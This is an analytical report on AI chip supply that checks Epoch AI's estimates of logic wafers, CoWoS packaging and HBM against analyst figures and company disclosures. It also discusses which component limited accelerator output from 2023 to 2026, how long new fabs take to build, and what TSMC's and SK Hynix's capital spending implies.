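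Nvidia's inventory also makes the HBM estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025, in which the four designers took 97% of supply, less secure than it looks. Epoch AI assigns all the part-built chips to that quarter, but Nvidia's financial year ended on 25 January 2026, so some of them must have used parts in January. The CoWoS estimate for the first quarter of 2025 is fragile too. Its central value is 99%, so many of the random draws go over 100%.

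Using annual totals doesn't reduce errors unrelated to timing. If the assumed wafer price is too low in every quarter, the annual estimate is off by about the same percentage as the quarterly ones.

### How the estimates compare with other figures

This may have happened with N3. Epoch AI reports that its wafer counts for 2025 are higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter, by 4% to 13%. The last column of the table shows the average price per wafer at which the two counts would agree, calculated by dividing TSMC's N3 revenue by SemiAnalysis's count.

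| Quarter of 2025 | N3 revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Price that would reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Over the whole year, that price is about $21,600, 8% above Epoch AI's central figure but within its range. The first- and third-quarter prices are just above the range. The difference is small for this kind of work and hardly changes the finding that AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced logic in 2025.

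The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, provided a good test of the cost estimates. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divided that amount by the estimated cost of an H20 to get 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Unnamed sources gave the same range for Nvidia's H20 stock, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025).

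The match is less precise than it seems. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge covered purchase commitments as well as excess stock (NVIDIA, 2025), so the match depends on using the right part of the charge. Some of the stock may also have been components rather than finished chips. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the charge was smaller than it had expected because it could reuse certain materials. The H20 is also a relatively old design, and Blackwell's packaging is harder, so a good estimate of the H20's cost is only weak evidence about Blackwell.

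For packaging, Epoch AI compares its figures with those of JP Morgan, a bank whose analysts estimate how many CoWoS wafers each designer uses.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI's CoWoS wafers | JP Morgan's CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI relative to JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 3% lower |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 9% higher |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 6% higher |
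| Google (Broadcom), 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 27% lower |
| Google (Broadcom), 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 16% lower |

JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's estimates agree well for Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI estimates 377,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2025. The two Broadcom estimates differ, possibly because JP Morgan counts everything Broadcom packages, which could include chips for Meta, while Epoch AI counts only TPUs. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so nobody outside the bank can confirm whether the difference in counting explains the gap.

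One forecast is much further from Epoch AI's figures. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use 535,000 wafers that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. That is 42% above Epoch AI's CoWoS figure for Nvidia and even further above its logic figure, which works out at about 280,000 wafers. The forecast is weak evidence against the dataset because Morgan Stanley made it before most of the year's production, and because it covers wafers for AI processors, a category that may not match either of Epoch AI's.

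TrendForce estimates designers' shares of the 2025 HBM market at 68% for Nvidia, 10% for AMD, 9% for Google and 8% for Amazon. Epoch AI estimates 69%, 7%, 8% and 6%, respectively.

### How independent are the checks?

Epoch AI describes the analysts as independent and regards their agreement as a reason for confidence in its annual figures. But agreement is strong evidence only if the analysts would have made different mistakes, and some of them probably share sources.

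CoWoS is the clearest case of estimates that look independent but may share a source. The forum post behind Epoch AI's capacity figures also gives customers' shares of 2025 demand, with 63% for Nvidia, 13% for Broadcom and 8% for AMD. Epoch AI checks its own results for Google and AMD against the Broadcom and AMD shares, so its capacity figures and part of the check on its results come from the same post. SemiMedia published the same capacities and shares in January 2025, attributing them to "industry insights", and a reader might mistake this for a second confirmation. Applying the post's 8% share for AMD to the 645,000 wafers calculated above also gives almost exactly JP Morgan's figure of 52,000. Both may be right, or both may come from the same supplier or leak, and it is impossible to tell which from the published figures.

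Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis as both a source and a check. It estimates Nvidia's sales partly from SemiAnalysis's prices for the H100 and Blackwell servers, then compares its wafer counts with SemiAnalysis's. The N3 comparison still has some value because Epoch AI's count comes from TSMC's revenue, not SemiAnalysis's chip prices.

Company disclosures are better tests of these estimates, but there are few of them. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figure is no longer a real test, because Epoch AI has used Huang's number to set its price assumptions. According to Epoch AI, its researchers fixed a coding error that had made prices too high, and the corrected count of H100s and H200s exceeded Nvidia's total. They then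 raised their price assumptions, which brought the estimate back close to its earlier value. They did not adjust the Blackwell estimate to remove its 15% shortfall.

The estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. Epoch AI originally estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of data centres that Amazon was building for Anthropic and guesses about the share of the chips at those sites. In February 2026 Amazon said that it had 1.4 million in place. The original estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and Epoch AI replaced it the following month.

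Most of Epoch AI's estimates are within about 10% of analysts' figures, but the two disclosures that Epoch AI had not already fitted its model to were 15% and 80% away from its estimates. Two disclosures are a very small sample, and Trainium2 was an unusually hard case because Amazon reports no chip sales. Still, the gaps suggest that agreement among analysts makes the estimates look more certain than they are. It seems reasonable to expect errors of 10% to 20% for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and errors can be far larger for companies that disclose little.

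### Open and proprietary models

Commercial research firms use data from closer to the factory. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers more than 85 products from 22 companies, including several Chinese ones, with history back to 2021 and forecasts to 2030. It uses the wafers that foundries have begun processing, the packaging capacity that designers have booked and the HBM that memory companies plan to build to estimate how many chips could be made. SemiAnalysis separately tracks chip shipments, reconciles the two counts and treats a gap between them as an early sign of a shortage.

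The approach has advantages over starting from revenue. Orders come months before sales, so they can support a forecast. As of late November 2026, by contrast, Epoch AI's dataset ran only to the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis also covers packaging at Samsung, Intel and Amkor, and more than 60 chip buyers, none of which appear in the components dataset.

Outsiders can't check most of SemiAnalysis's model. The company sells it to institutions as a spreadsheet, separately from its newsletter, and quotes prices on request. Its public description doesn't explain where the figures for orders and yields come from, or which of the two counts takes precedence when they disagree. Most charts in the article on chip shortages by Chiam and colleagues list only SemiAnalysis's own models as their source. Readers can sometimes check a published figure. The N3 wafer counts, for example, are consistent with TSMC's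 revenue at a plausible price per wafer. Readers can't check forecasts this way, such as the one that AI will take 86% of N3 output in 2027. Customers such as memory companies and cloud providers can compare the model with their own orders, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

Epoch AI's data and the code behind its sales estimates are free to download, so a reader who thinks an N3 wafer costs $21,600 can enter that price and recalculate the estimates. Epoch AI also publishes its larger revisions. But it bases its TPU mix largely on conversations with experts, and takes some of its prices from analysts who sell their research. Readers can't tell whether those numbers are right, even though they can see how Epoch AI used them.

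## Which part has been in shortest supply since 2023?

Packaging was the scarcest part of an accelerator until about the spring of 2025, and high-bandwidth memory became the scarcest later that year. In 2026 logic wafers, memory and packaging have all been in short supply at the same time, and analysts disagree about which of them limits output.

### From packaging to memory

There is little evidence for 2023. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was only about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, and it more than doubled in 2024. Chiam and colleagues name CoWoS and data-centre power among the constraints on the AI build-out that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

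Epoch AI's components dataset has better numbers for 2024 and 2025. The amounts in the table are its supply estimates multiplied by the shares used by the four designers it covers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). The HBM figures for the second quarter of 2025 are rougher because they are the annual total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | CoWoS wafers | Share of HBM sales | HBM purchases |
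|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 102,000 | 64% | $4.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 123,000 | 85% | $5.6 billion |
| Q2 2025 | 83% | 124,000 | About 80% | $6.3 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 149,000 | 92% | $8.7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 166,000 | 97% | $10.9 billion |

By contrast, the same four designers used only about 7% of the world's 3 to 5 nm logic wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four combined.

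In late 2024 and early 2025 the designers were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said repeatedly that CoWoS packaging was sold out. TSMC then opened more lines, and according to Epoch AI's figures, capacity grew by about a fifth between the first and second quarters of 2025. Yet the designers used almost the same number of wafers in both quarters. If packaging had still been the only constraint, they should have used about a fifth more.

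Part of the explanation is that the spare capacity was of the wrong type. Stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell chips need stayed in short supply. The US licence requirement that halted Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025 probably contributed, because the H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, which uses CoWoS-S. The new lines may also have opened later than Epoch AI assumes.

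Memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the four designers' HBM purchases more than doubled, while world HBM sales rose by only half. Much of the increase came from higher memory per chip, since a B300 carries more than three times as much HBM as an H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, or from 46% to 69% of world HBM sales.

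The rest came from a change of buyers, as Chinese companies stopped stockpiling when the US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, and Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Sales to customers other than the four designers fell from about $2.65 billion in that quarter to about $940 million in the next.

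In the dataset, the four designers accounted for about 87% of CoWoS capacity, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic in 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM, and about 12% for logic. The difference is mostly due to timing. The separate analysis uses a sixteen-week lag for logic, so it compares 2025's chips with the wafers TSMC made between about September 2024 and August 2025. TSMC made fewer wafers in that period than in calendar 2025, so the same number of dies is a larger share.

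### Why a high share does not prove a shortage

Epoch AI infers from the contrast between these shares that CoWoS and HBM were the main bottlenecks of 2025. This is probably right, but the shares alone are not enough to show it. Accelerators are almost the only products that use HBM and CoWoS, so accelerator designers would buy nearly all of both even if the factories had spare capacity.

The CoWoS share is still informative because Epoch AI divides by what TSMC's lines could process. Idle lines would lower the share, so 98% means the lines were nearly full. For HBM, Epoch AI divides by what the memory companies sold. That total excludes idle capacity, so the share could be 97% in either a glut or a shortage.

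Some of the 97% is also memory that was not yet in any chip. Epoch AI counts HBM when Nvidia buys it, and its central assumptions imply that Nvidia had about $1.4 billion of HBM in stock in January 2026, about $1 billion of it bought in the fourth quarter. Without that stockpile, the four designers' share for the quarter would be about 88%.

A part can also be scarce when accelerators use only a small share of it. In 2025 the other 90% of advanced logic wafers went mostly to phone and computer chips. If all of TSMC's lines had been full, an extra wafer for accelerators might have been as hard to get as an extra stack of memory. The low share does mean that accelerator designers had other buyers to outbid for wafers, whereas by late 2025 hardly anyone else was buying HBM.

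Nobody can observe a bottleneck directly. Four kinds of evidence indicate one better than share of use does, though each can mislead.

| Evidence | Sign that a part is the bottleneck | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Buyers pay ever more for an extra unit | A supplier may hold its price down and ration instead |
| Delivery time | New orders wait longer | Customers who expect rationing ask for more than they need |
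| Idle stock | Other parts, or the lines that make them, stand idle | Buyers hoard scarce parts, so a stockpile of a part may mean that it is scarce |
| Lost or changed orders | Customers go to second-choice suppliers or redesign the chip to use less of the part | They may have other reasons, such as cost |

For 2025, these tests support Epoch AI's order of events better than the shares do. CoWoS-S built up in the middle of the year, as idle stock does when something else has become the limit. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make that year. Customers also reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines, which suggests that memory was in short supply.

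### The N3 shortage of 2026

Chiam and colleagues argued in March 2026 that the bottleneck had moved again, to logic wafers on TSMC's N3 node. N3 began earning revenue in 2023, and for its first few years it was mostly used for phone and PC chips, with Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel as the main customers. AI accelerators stayed largely on the older N5 family, so the two groups of buyers did not compete for the same wafers.

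In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their main accelerator lines to N3 at almost the same time. AMD had moved earlier, with the MI350. Its MI400 uses the newer N2 for compute dies and N3 for some of the others. The processors and switches in the same racks also need N3 wafers, as do some of the chips that drive optical cables.

SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Comparing these figures with Epoch AI's 10% for 2025 would exaggerate the increase, because Epoch AI counts only accelerator dies as a share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers, whereas SemiAnalysis also counts processors and network chips and divides by N3 alone.

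TSMC could not respond quickly. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI build-out had begun in late 2022, and by 2026 it had run out of cleanroom space for more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected its N3 lines to run at over 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of that year. They described CoWoS as tight but easing, and expected memory to be the next constraint, since accelerator designers would soon run short of HBM if phone makers gave up N3 wafers. HBM is difficult to supply partly because Nvidia and others wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and the memory companies struggled to reach that speed with acceptable yields.

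TSMC's accounts are consistent with this. N3 supplied 33% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, up from 28% in the last quarter of 2025. Total revenue also grew, so N3 revenue must have risen roughly 60% in nine months. Higher prices account for some of that, but TSMC was clearly making many more N3 wafers and was still short of them.

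The N3 wafer shortage affected some accelerators more than others. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026. Blackwell uses N5, so a lack of N3 wafers cannot limit it directly, and memory or CoWoS-L is more likely to be the constraint. The shortage still affects Blackwell indirectly, because TSMC has been converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers.

### TSMC's own account

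TSMC makes the logic wafers and does most of the packaging, so its managers should know which is scarcer. In October 2025 they called both kinds of capacity very tight, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of the company's earnings call. In January 2026 they said that TSMC's wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They were answering a question about whether a lack of electricity would hold back AI, so they were comparing wafers with power, not with memory or packaging, and the statement doesn't clearly support SemiAnalysis.

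By July the emphasis had moved to packaging. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival process because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. This suggests that wafers were not TSMC's only constraint. Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply.

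In October 2026 TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply, after allowing for customers' finances and the power available to data centres, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Its decisions to expand capacity were more informative. Wei explained that TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, but it was already adding three N3 factories and had now decided on another in Tainan (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC described packaging in milder terms than in July. Its finance chief said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that the company would ensure sufficient capacity (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

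### Applying the tests to late 2026

Prices point most strongly to memory. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that the company's operating margin reached 80%. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Samsung forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier. These figures cover far more than HBM. They show that DRAM of all kinds was scarce, which makes HBM production harder to expand, but they don't measure the HBM shortage itself.

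TSMC's prices have moved much less. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, published in October 2026, cites a TrendForce report that TSMC was considering charging up to 20% more for CoWoS and 5% to 10% more for advanced wafers in 2027, which TSMC had not confirmed. Customers wanting more than their allocation might pay premiums that would raise some costs by as much as 25%. Those premiums are the most relevant figure because they reflect the price of an additional wafer beyond a customer's allocation.

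TSMC allocates its wafers among customers, so the shortage lengthens the queue more than it raises the price. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. Prices therefore don't show that wafers are much less scarce than memory.

On its October earnings call, SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Long-term agreements with fourteen large customers covered more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. However, "sold out" also included volumes that were still under negotiation.

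SK Hynix also said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). That ratio is a poor measure of real need, because customers who expect to receive half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for double, and several of them may be planning to win the same data-centre business. Wei made the same point when an analyst asked how TSMC assesses demand: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC says it checks the progress of data centres itself, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in inventory. The signed agreements are better evidence of demand because they include deposits.

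The reported packaging delays are for equipment. Tom's Hardware gives lead times of up to eight months, compared with three to six before, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives at least seven to nine months. These delays limit how fast TSMC can add packaging lines, but they don't show how long a chip designer waits for a package.

The packaging shortage is easiest to see in diverted orders. The research firm DIGITIMES expects CoWoS to be fully booked in 2027 and some packaging of AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera server processors to go to ASE and Amkor instead. It expects the two companies to do 466,000 wafers of this kind of packaging in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Some of Amazon's Trainium3 chips are due to move to Intel's packaging in the first half of 2027.

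But diverting work to other packagers also relieves a shortage. Each processor that ASE packages leaves room on TSMC's lines for an accelerator, so a lack of CoWoS now prevents fewer chips from being made than it did in early 2025, when the alternatives were less developed. Those alternatives may still disappoint. In October, Wei was asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's process and then could not get enough of it. He first avoided a direct answer and then indicated that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

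The planned expansion of CoWoS is large enough to ease the shortage during 2027, though perhaps not early in the year. DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Tom's Hardware cites estimates of just over 106,000 for TSMC's monthly capacity in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. If both are year-end figures and capacity grows steadily between them, it would average about 167,000 wafers a month in 2027. That is 7% less than customers need, though capacity would exceed demand by the end of the year.

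Because only three companies supply HBM, designers have fewer ways around a shortage, and some are changing their chips instead. SK Hynix's managers said in October that customers were moving from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight because HBM was limited and they wanted to build more accelerators with it. This fits the reports about Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and is the strongest evidence that memory is the bottleneck. If N3 wafers were the only limit, putting less memory on each chip would make the chips worse without increasing their number.

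The evidence has weaknesses. SK Hynix sells the memory and was reassuring investors who feared that shorter stacks would reduce its sales. A designer might also choose eight layers because they are cheaper or easier to make. The managers added that larger memory dies in the next generation, HBM4E, would make up for much of the lost capacity. If so, designers would be giving up less than the layer count suggests. And Rubin Ultra is a 2027 product, so the change is better evidence of how much memory Nvidia expects to get that year than of what limited its output in 2026.

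SemiAnalysis and SK Hynix therefore disagree less than they seem to about whether N3 or HBM is the bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March, mainly about 2026, and expected memory to be the next limit. N3 wafers are the most plausible bottleneck in 2026 for the chips that need them, and HBM looks like the stronger candidate for 2027, especially if TSMC's new N3 factories start on time. Packaging has been nearly as scarce as both.

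We should expect the limits to be close together, because suppliers plan around one another. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it will not have. Designers can likewise adjust the memory per chip to the supply of the other parts. With the limits this close, knowing which part is the current bottleneck is less useful than knowing how close the next one is.

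The next shortage may be in testing capacity rather than in any of these three parts. According to Tom's Hardware, a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests mean each machine can test fewer chips, so a factory with enough dies, memory and packaging could still fall behind. Most capacity models, including Epoch AI's, leave out testing capacity.

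## How long does new capacity take, and who decides to build it?

A new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output, so the companies that make logic wafers, memory and packages have to decide how much to build long before they know how many accelerators their customers will want.

In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to speed, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). He was answering an analyst's question about Elon Musk's plan to build chip factories, and said there were "no shortcuts", as SemiWiki quotes the call.

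### From an empty site to full output

Before it can build a factory, a company needs land, permits, electricity and water. In the United States, federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to an Epoch AI analysis of lead times. Epoch AI expects these reviews to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. At SK Hynix's large site at Yongin, in South Korea, the power and water supply for the first two factories was 99% complete by August 2026, almost a year before construction of the second was due to start.

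Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, the sealed hall that houses the machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says the cleanroom's ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds to remove stray particles. The machines, called tools, go in next. According to Epoch AI, delivery takes 12 to 18 months, so companies order tools well before the building is ready. An EUV machine leaves the Netherlands in pieces on many planes, and reassembling and testing it takes months. Output then rises gradually as more tools start up and engineers improve the yield.

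Recent projects show how long some of these steps take, though most of the dates below are company targets. The memory dates come from SK Hynix (2026), Avcioglu's *South Korean chipmaker to invest $38.1B in new memory chip plants* (2026) and Park's *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead* (2026). The Arizona dates come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and from 张, who covers the October call.

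| Project | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix Y2 (DRAM, including HBM) | Start of construction to first cleanroom | 23 months |
| SK Hynix M17 (flash memory) | Start of construction to first cleanroom | 22 months |
| SK Hynix P&T7 (packaging) | Start to end of construction | About 20 months |
| SK Hynix M15X (memory) | First tools to first mass production | About 4 months |
| SK Hynix M15X (memory) | First tools to full output | About 20 months |
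| TSMC's second Arizona factory (N3) | Finished building to volume production | At least 15 months |

A packaging plant takes almost as long to build as a memory factory. Yet CoWoS capacity more than doubled during 2024, partly because the space already existed. TSMC had opened a packaging plant in 2023 that could eventually process up to 83,000 wafers a month, according to a 2024 Epoch AI study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030. That is more than five times TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at the time. To expand there, TSMC had to buy and install tools, and packaging tools are simpler than those for making wafers.

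Logic factories can also expand faster in an existing building. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five, depending on whether one counts to the first wafers or to full output. Converting N5 tools to N3 reduces TSMC's N5 capacity, but the company also plans to close two old factories that make smaller wafers and use the space for advanced production.

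SK Hynix's board approved the money for Y2 in August 2026, and construction is due to start in July 2027. If tools go in as quickly as they did at M15X, the factory will make its first wafers in late 2029, more than three years after the decision. The spending continues until October 2031.

Announcement dates are a poor guide to how long new capacity takes. In April 2026 Wei described a new N3 factory in Tainan that would reach volume production in the first half of 2027, nine to fourteen months later. In October he said that TSMC had decided on another, due in the first half of 2028. Building a chip factory from nothing takes more than nine months, so TSMC must have started work on the first factory earlier or already had a suitable building. A forecaster who added three years to the April announcement would have expected the first wafers about two years too late.

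### Why cleanroom space is short in 2026

TSMC and the memory companies ran out of spare capacity for different reasons. TSMC raised its capital spending too late for the AI boom, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected that it would not be able to add enough N3 capacity to meet demand for the next two years. During that time, a customer can get more N3 wafers only if another customer gives some up.

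Patel says that memory companies lost money in 2023, when memory prices were low, and started few new factories over three or four years. Prices did not recover strongly until 2025, and the companies took another three to six months to respond. Because construction takes a further two years, Patel expected few new factories to be ready for tools before late 2027 or 2028.

That account slightly overstates the gap. SK Hynix began installing tools at M15X in October 2025 and expects the factory to make around 50,000 wafers a month by mid-2027. Evertiq's *SK hynix to Invest $15 billion in Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* (2026) reports that the company has also moved the opening of its first cleanroom at Yongin from May to February 2027. But that is one of six cleanrooms in the factory, and it will open without a full set of working tools. Large additions to DRAM output before 2028 still look unlikely.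 Micron found a quicker way to add capacity by buying an existing factory in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips.

Both industries are now building at the same time, which creates a shortage of construction workers. A TSMC senior vice-president said in September 2026 that the company had 13 factories under construction in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to SBS's *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족"* (2026). That is four to five times its past scale of construction. The executive named the worker shortage, in both Taiwan and the United States, as the biggest obstacle. More money can draw workers from other projects, but training new ones takes time.

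Patel expects cleanrooms to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027. Later in the decade, when the buildings are ready, the main limit may be the supply of EUV machines.

### A simulation of late capacity

A short calculation shows why these delays matter so much. Suppose demand grows at a rate g each year and suppliers plan for a rate f. New capacity takes L years, so the capacity that opens today is what suppliers ordered L years ago. If demand was then D, they ordered enough for D × (1 + f)^L, while demand has actually reached D × (1 + g)^L. Dividing one by the other gives the shortfall:

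Demand ÷ capacity = ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + f))^L

A forecast of 50% annual growth is realistic, since TSMC was predicting around 2024 that demand for AI servers would grow by 50% a year for five years, according to Epoch AI. Actual growth of 100% is also plausible, at least for a while, since the four big designers' HBM purchases more than doubled in a year. In the table, demand grows from 100 to 800 over three years.

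| Delay | Demand when suppliers ordered | Capacity in year three | Demand ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 400 | 600 | 1.33 |
| Two years | 200 | 450 | 1.78 |
| Three years | 100 | 338 | 2.37 |

All three suppliers made the same mistake about growth, but the error compounded over three years for the one with the longest delay. If an accelerator needs all three inputs, output in year three is 338. The input with a one-year delay then has 44% of its capacity idle, and the one with a two-year delay has 25%. The suppliers of those two inputs have no reason to keep building at that pace, so they slow down to match the slowest input, as TSMC does with CoWoS.

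The formula alone would have given the wrong bottleneck for 2023, when packaging was in shortest supply despite being the quickest input to expand. The formula assumes that every input starts out in balance with AI demand, but logic and DRAM factories were already making large numbers of parts for phones and computers, and some of that capacity could move to accelerators. CoWoS packaging had few other uses from which capacity could be moved. Patel argues that little capacity is now left to move, so the inputs with the longest construction times have become the limit.

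The calculation also favours suppliers by assuming that they can see true demand each time they order. In a shortage, they see their own sales more clearly than the sales they missed. If they add 50% a year to what they sold rather than to what customers wanted, the gap grows by a third every year even when the delay is only one year, reaching 1.33 after one year, 1.78 after two and 2.37 after three. To avoid this, suppliers have to believe what customers say about their unfilled orders.

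Real suppliers can shorten the delay by converting tools or getting more wafers from existing lines, and higher prices reduce demand. The ratios are therefore better read as a measure of the pressure that builds up than as a forecast of how many chips will be missing.

### How much capacity does a bigger budget buy?

Companies publish their spending plans, so forecasters try to infer future capacity from them. Epoch AI's 2024 study did this for TSMC. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by about 8%, from 8.2 million to roughly 16.5 million wafers a year. Epoch AI assumed that capacity is proportional to spending raised to some power, which keeps the ratio between the two growth rates roughly constant. If spending grew by 50% a year, to match the expected growth in AI servers, capacity would grow by:

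50% × 8 ÷ 15 = about 27% a year

Allowing for spending growth of 30% to 70% gives a range of 16% to 37%.

The 8% counts wafers on all of TSMC's nodes, including old ones unrelated to AI. Capacity on a single new node can grow much faster. TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Epoch AI used a range of 5% to 20% annual growth for advanced wafers, so the 27% is above its range.

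A deeper problem with Epoch AI's 27% figure is that spending pays only for additions to capacity. If capacity was growing by 8% a year, spending 50% more would expand it by at most 12%. The historical trend also implies that each unit of new capacity cost about 6.5% more every year, since 1.15 ÷ 1.08 = 1.065. If that continues and spending rises 50% every year, capacity would grow by about 10% in the first year, 17% in the third and 27% in the sixth, ignoring construction time. If spending kept rising at that rate, capacity growth would approach 41%. Epoch AI's figure is therefore too high for the next few years and too low for a boom that lasts a decade.

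Much of TSMC's 2026 spending is for factories that will open in 2027 or 2028, so it won't add capacity before then. Some of it also buys less capacity per dollar than before, if factories abroad cost more to build. TSMC expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, which suggests wafers cost more to make there.

TSMC's 2026 budget is close to a real test of the 50% case. The company's capital spending was $40 billion to $41 billion in 2025. It first planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and by October it had raised that range to $60 billion to $64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of the range, it would have to spend $19.4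 billion in the last quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. The year's total may fall short because TSMC cannot get buildings and tools quickly enough.

Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's capital spending in 2027 is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. These would be increases of 21%, 37% and 45% over the middle of the 2026 range. Even by Epoch AI's ratio, they would add between 11% and 24% to capacity, well below the growth in demand for accelerators. TSMC's own, much vaguer guidance is that it will spend more in 2026 to 2028 than the roughly $100 billion it spent in the previous three years. Two years at the 2026 rate would exceed that total.

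Memory companies' plans are harder to compare because they cover several years. In August 2026, SK Hynix decided to invest 54 trillion won (about $38 billion), with 35.2 trillion for Y2 and the rest for the M17 flash factory. The first Yongin factory will cost 31 trillion won before equipment. M15X has a budget of 20 trillion won, and the new packaging plant will cost 19 trillion.

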